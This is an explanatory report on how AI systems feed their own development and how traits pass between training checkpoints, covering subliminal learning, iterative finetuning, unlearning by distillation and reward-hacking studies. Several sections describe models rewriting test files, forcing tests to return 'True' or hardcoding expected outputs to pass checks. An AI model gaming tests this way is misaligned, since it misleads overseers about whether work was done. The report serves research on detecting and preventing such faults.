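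gwern was guessing at OpenAI's methods from outside when he linked o1 to its successor o3, and participants in the discussion disagreed about whether o3 had a larger base model than o1 or the same one. If it was the same, the improvement came from further training on an old base and isn't evidence about whether gains carry over to a newly pretrained model. gwern's suggestion that Anthropic kept a large Claude model private and distilled it into a smaller one is also a guess.

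Even when a new model is known to have been trained on the old model's answers, the effect is usually unclear because the pretraining data, network size and RL all change at the same time. A developer could isolate the effect by training two copies of one new base model, one with the old model's answers and one without, and giving both the same RL. The developer would have to repeat the test in the next generation to find out whether the benefit grows.

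### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can also speed up their own development by writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to using chatbots for short snippets, and then to using agents that sometimes write whole files. This research loop is separate from the data loop, in which a model writes training examples, and a model could contribute to either one without the other.

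Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the research loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Automating all of the research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the systems' ability to find them.

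Their model follows an improvement around the loop. More capable AI increases effective research effort *R*, the extra effort raises algorithmic efficiency *A* (how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability), and higher efficiency raises capability *C*. The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1 .$$

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set C = e^ECI, so the index is the natural logarithm of C.

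They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the first factor 1. The last factor is about 6.5, so the middle one has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude, though they consider it very likely an overestimate. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to roughly 0.6 of a further point, so the effect fades. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

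The margin is small, and the inputs are rough. The engineers' estimate comes from the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point gain exactly. The average could also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The threshold goes back up if research effort has also grown faster than they assume. That is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

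In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the speed of progress doesn't show whether a system has crossed the threshold, because the system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without a crossing.

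Data is one of the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, and it connects the two loops. They think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems might take over more of the work of producing post-training data, including designing RL environments. That could ease the data loop's shortage of problems, probably first for tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this kind of progress may come in spurts. If two parts of training each use half of the computing power, reducing one part's use to zero only halves the total, and the other part then limits further savings.

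## Which traits and faults pass from one checkpoint to the next

A verifier checks whether an answer is right, but a model trained on the accepted answers also imitates their other features, such as tone, word choice and habits of reasoning. Faults can therefore pass from one round to the next along with the skill the developer selected for.

### Habits that the reward happens to favour

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain some verbal habit. If the verifier accepts answers with and without the habit equally often, the share among accepted answers stays at 2%. If it accepts 60% of the answers with the habit and 40% of the others, the share rises to 3%. Ten rounds at the same acceptance rates would raise it to 54%. Grading against an answer key stops favouring the habit once the model gets nearly everything right, but a judge that gives the style higher scores can go on favouring it.

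OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

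The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins and other creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Model-written answers then went into later SFT data. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It's unclear how much of the habit GPT-5.5 got from the SFT data and how much from its own RL.

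Goblins are at least easy to search for. A filter can't remove a trait that leaves no recognisable trace in the text.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing visibly to do with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

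1. Tell a model in its prompt that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings with 100 answers to each.

The copy sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The effect is less consistent in open models. Researchers have seen it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1.

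Training on the numbers can pass on the trait because the same network produces both the numbers and the animal names. The cat prompt slightly changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to digits. The student can match those probabilities by learning them directly or by becoming a little more like a model that favors cats. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the effect depends on the positions where teacher and student would predict different digits. Leaving those positions out of the training removes the effect.

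A short calculation shows why a shared starting point would matter in the training loop, where the teacher's weights have changed. Let the student start at weights θ₀ and let the teacher be θ₀ + δ after some RL. If δ is small, the KL divergence from teacher to student on any set of prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0-\delta)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta_0-\delta),$$

where the matrix F measures how strongly the outputs on those prompts respond to changes in the weights. One small training step from θ₀ then moves the student by ηFδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

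$$\delta^{\top}(\eta F\delta) = \eta\,\delta^{\top}F\delta \ge 0,$$

because a KL divergence can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step never points away from the teacher's weights, and it usually points at least slightly towards them. A student with unrelated starting weights has no such tendency. The result covers one small step towards a nearby teacher that the student imitates without any filter, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait comes across. Nor does it apply directly to the cat experiment, in which the teacher had a different prompt and not different weights.

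Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each, whose rank determines how complex a change it can make. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but it was 1% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. The rank-32 student's share also fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) that it had seen in training.

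This is reassuring for developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights, but it isn't conclusive. The strongest effects were in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also mainly studied favourite animals, and other traits might behave differently.

Restarting from the base model gives little protection here, because the RL checkpoint that writes the data descends from the same base model. This shared origin makes the checkpoint a stable token-by-token teacher, but it may also help the checkpoint pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. Because the traits are sensitive to prompts, testing under a single prompt can miss them. One student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in fewer than 1% under Qwen's own system prompt. A developer who tested it only under Qwen's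 prompt would have missed the trait.

### Does a trait grow when the cycle repeats?

A trait that passes from one checkpoint to the next could fade, stay the same or grow over further rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits: a mystical "bliss" style, misalignment (such as reckless financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misanthropy. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

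Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples showing one trait. This seed model wrote new text, the next model trained on that text, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

| Training method | Start of each cycle | What happened to the traits |
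|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat answers | Original model | Mostly faded or stayed level |
| Training on free-form documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Preference training | Latest model | Grew reliably for some traits |
| Preference training | Original model | Mostly faded or stayed level |

In the SFT experiments, larger datasets made a trait last longer but didn't make it grow. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait persisted for 20 cycles. The few cases of growth were sensitive to small changes in dataset size. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new ones, but with 26 seed examples it had nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle.

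Roe and colleagues then repeated the amplifying SFT runs with new random seeds. When they reused the same seed model, none of ten repeats reproduced the growth for "lucky", but five of ten did for sycophancy. When they retrained the seed model too, no repeat reproduced the growth. Growth in the document experiments was also rare, at 4.4% of trials, but it held up somewhat better when they changed the training settings.

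The preference experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. To imitate users who always prefer the newest version, the experiments used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme.

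The mathematics of DPO helps to explain the difference between continuing and restarting. If M₀ is the original model and M_{j−1} the latest, a perfectly trained successor satisfies

$$M_j \;\propto\; M_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{M_{j-1}}{M_0}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where M_start is the model that the cycle begins from and β again penalises drift from it. Take β = 1, and suppose the latest model is three times as likely as the original to give a superstitious answer, compared with a plain one. If the cycle restarts from M₀, the formula reduces to M_j = M_{j−1}, an exact copy, and the factor stays at 3. If the cycle continues from the latest model, the factor becomes 9, then 81.

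With β below 1, though, the formula predicts that traits will grow even with restarts. Some of Roe and colleagues' runs used a β as low as 0.1, but they mostly saw no growth, which suggests that each cycle was too short to get near the ideal result. The one restarted configuration in which a trait did grow supports this explanation, since it combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never declined. Even there, growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting therefore probably protects a model best when each round trains it only moderately.

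When a trait grew from one checkpoint to the next, the text usually got worse. The final models in one "lucky" SFT run produced little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. The DPO models were more worrying because their sentences became very short, but GPT-4o-mini still rated most of them as coherent.

Roe and colleagues show that copying alone rarely strengthens a trait. However, they didn't test RL with task rewards, which is half of the training loop, and their SFT cycles had no verifier, so nothing in them favoured a trait. In the full loop, RL can strengthen a trait before the next model copies it. A restart doesn't undo this if the trait is visible in the data and the next RL stage rewards it again. The study also used small datasets, single-turn conversations and only 12 test questions per trait, and its 15-point threshold excludes slower growth.

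### Dishonest solutions that pass the tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might rewrite the test file so that every program passes. A filter that keeps whatever passes would count this as a success.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could count cases of cheating exactly. The model has to combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always return "True". A separate check that training never uses determines whether the model solved the original problem.

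Khalifa and colleagues sampled about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or roughly 190, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a real solution. They fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then ran GRPO with a reward for passing the test.

Without this SFT, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were not among them, but after the SFT their hacking rates rose from near zero to above 96% during RL. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the outcome depends heavily on the model.

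Reward hacking probably starts on hard problems, where right answers are rare, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts make up more of the accepted total. RL on those problems then mostly reinforces cheating, which can spread to easier problems through the shared weights. Some models in the experiment stopped using correct methods they had used before.

The habit also spread to another programming test, HumanEval, where the models were shown a few of the test cases. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those cases, the share that a judging model classed as hacks rose from 3% to 38%. Instead of overwriting the test, as in training, the models wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs.

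When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before SFT and ran the same RL, hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any version they tried. It is therefore worth checking SFT data more strictly than the RL reward does, since the stricter check takes more work but is needed only once. However, two of the eight models discovered cheating by themselves during RL, so a clean dataset isn't a complete defence. Penalising tampering with the files during RL also reduced hacking and let honest performance improve.

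The teacher in this experiment was an outside model that seldom cheated. If a developer instead used a checkpoint that cheats 96% of the time as the teacher and kept every answer that passed the tests, nearly all the data would be hacks. Restarting from the honest base model wouldn't help, because training on that data would teach the student to cheat.

Another defence is to add a second reward that a network learns from demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried this on the same task. Even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, the model rarely cheated, and its accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained on the true reward. The paper doesn't claim the method will always prevent hacking. The method relies on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour, and a checkpoint that has already learned to cheat can't supply them.

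### When correct answers teach hacking

Removing every dishonest answer still may not be enough. On the forum LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a model cheat more by training it only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case as an exception. The experiment had three steps:

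1. Sample solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to write such exceptions. With this prompt, 28% of the solutions were hacks.
2. Take ten samples per problem and keep only honest solutions. This left 146, which the researchers also inspected by hand.
3. Fine-tune the model on those solutions with the system prompt removed.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same data with the system prompt left in place made it cheat less.

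The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. In half of the reasoning texts, the model mentioned the test cases. It said it intended to pass them in 32% of the texts, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered working around the false test, then decided to write the correct logic first. This reasoning was a response to the system prompt, but the student was trained without that prompt, so it learned to bring up test-passing unprompted. That seems to have influenced its programs more than the honest programs in its training data did.

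Subliminal learning can't explain all of this. It shouldn't carry over to other base models, but when the researchers trained several other OpenAI models on the same solutions, each cheated more than a copy of the same model trained with the system prompt left in. Compared with before training, GPT-4o cheated more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. Honest examples may therefore improve a model that already cheats a lot.

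Several commenters on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, to test whether the reasoning is responsible for the effect. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today, and they confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

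The result matters for the training loop because several of its methods remove part of the prompt between sampling and training. STaR deletes the hint that gives the correct answer, and self-distillation hides the privileged information from the student. Although a hint is not deliberately bad like the instruction in this experiment, a student can still learn reasoning that made sense only with the missing text, as happened with the model that cited a reference solution it had never received. A filter for such data should check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

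### What a fresh network leaves behind

Developers sometimes want a model to lose an ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. Existing "unlearning" methods train the model to stop showing it, but a little further fine-tuning usually brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation can make the removal last.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They used another model, trained only on English, as the ideal target. They trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched it almost perfectly. When the students were then fine-tuned on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the one that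 started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

In practice a developer has no such ideal target, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods and used the result as the teacher. A randomly initialized student again relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed teacher did. The suppression must come before the student's training, because a teacher that still shows the ability can pass it on. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, the teacher that had been worst at separating wanted from unwanted skills also produced a student that was less resistant to relearning.

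Training a new network from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β, unrelated to the earlier penalty, scales the noise. Erasing more makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues also removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with less impressive results. Relearning became slower, but scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were 4.88% lower on average. They suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much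 text as the original pretraining.

Restarting from the base model still carries over everything learned in pretraining. Continuing from the latest weights is riskier because later training may hide a fault without removing it.

A new model generation begins with random weights, so it can't inherit a hidden ability from the old network's weights. It may still learn the ability from its own pretraining data. It also loses any useful skill that the old model's answers don't demonstrate. Lee and colleagues studied deliberately suppressed abilities, so their results don't show that habits such as reward hacking would disappear in the same way.

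### Testing between rounds

A developer can't rely on training scores to find inherited faults. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks, and even a complete record of the training run doesn't help a monitor detect them. When the verifier accepts an answer, the model gets the same reward and the same update whether the answer is right or a hack, so the record is the same either way. The argument assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, such as results from hidden tests or human checks.

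The sample has to be large enough to catch rare faults. If 1.2% of the kept answers are hacks, as in the o4-mini data, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 30% of the time. With 250 answers, the risk falls to about 5%. Sampling mainly from accepted answers to hard problems is more efficient, because those are more likely to be hacks.

Roe and colleagues compared every cycle with the seed model. This is safer than comparing it only with the previous cycle, because a trait that grows by three points per cycle could pass for noise each time and still be 15 points stronger after five cycles. They advise developers who keep training the same weights to track undesirable traits that are likely to please human raters, such as exaggerated positivity. The goblin and wolf cases are good reasons to run these tests both with and without the prompts used in training.

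A model can stop showing an ability without losing it, and ordinary questions can miss this. Lee and colleagues tested for it by briefly fine-tuning a model on examples of the unwanted ability and measuring how fast its performance recovered. Developers could run the same test on a copy of each new checkpoint and compare the result with that of a model that never had the ability, if one exists.
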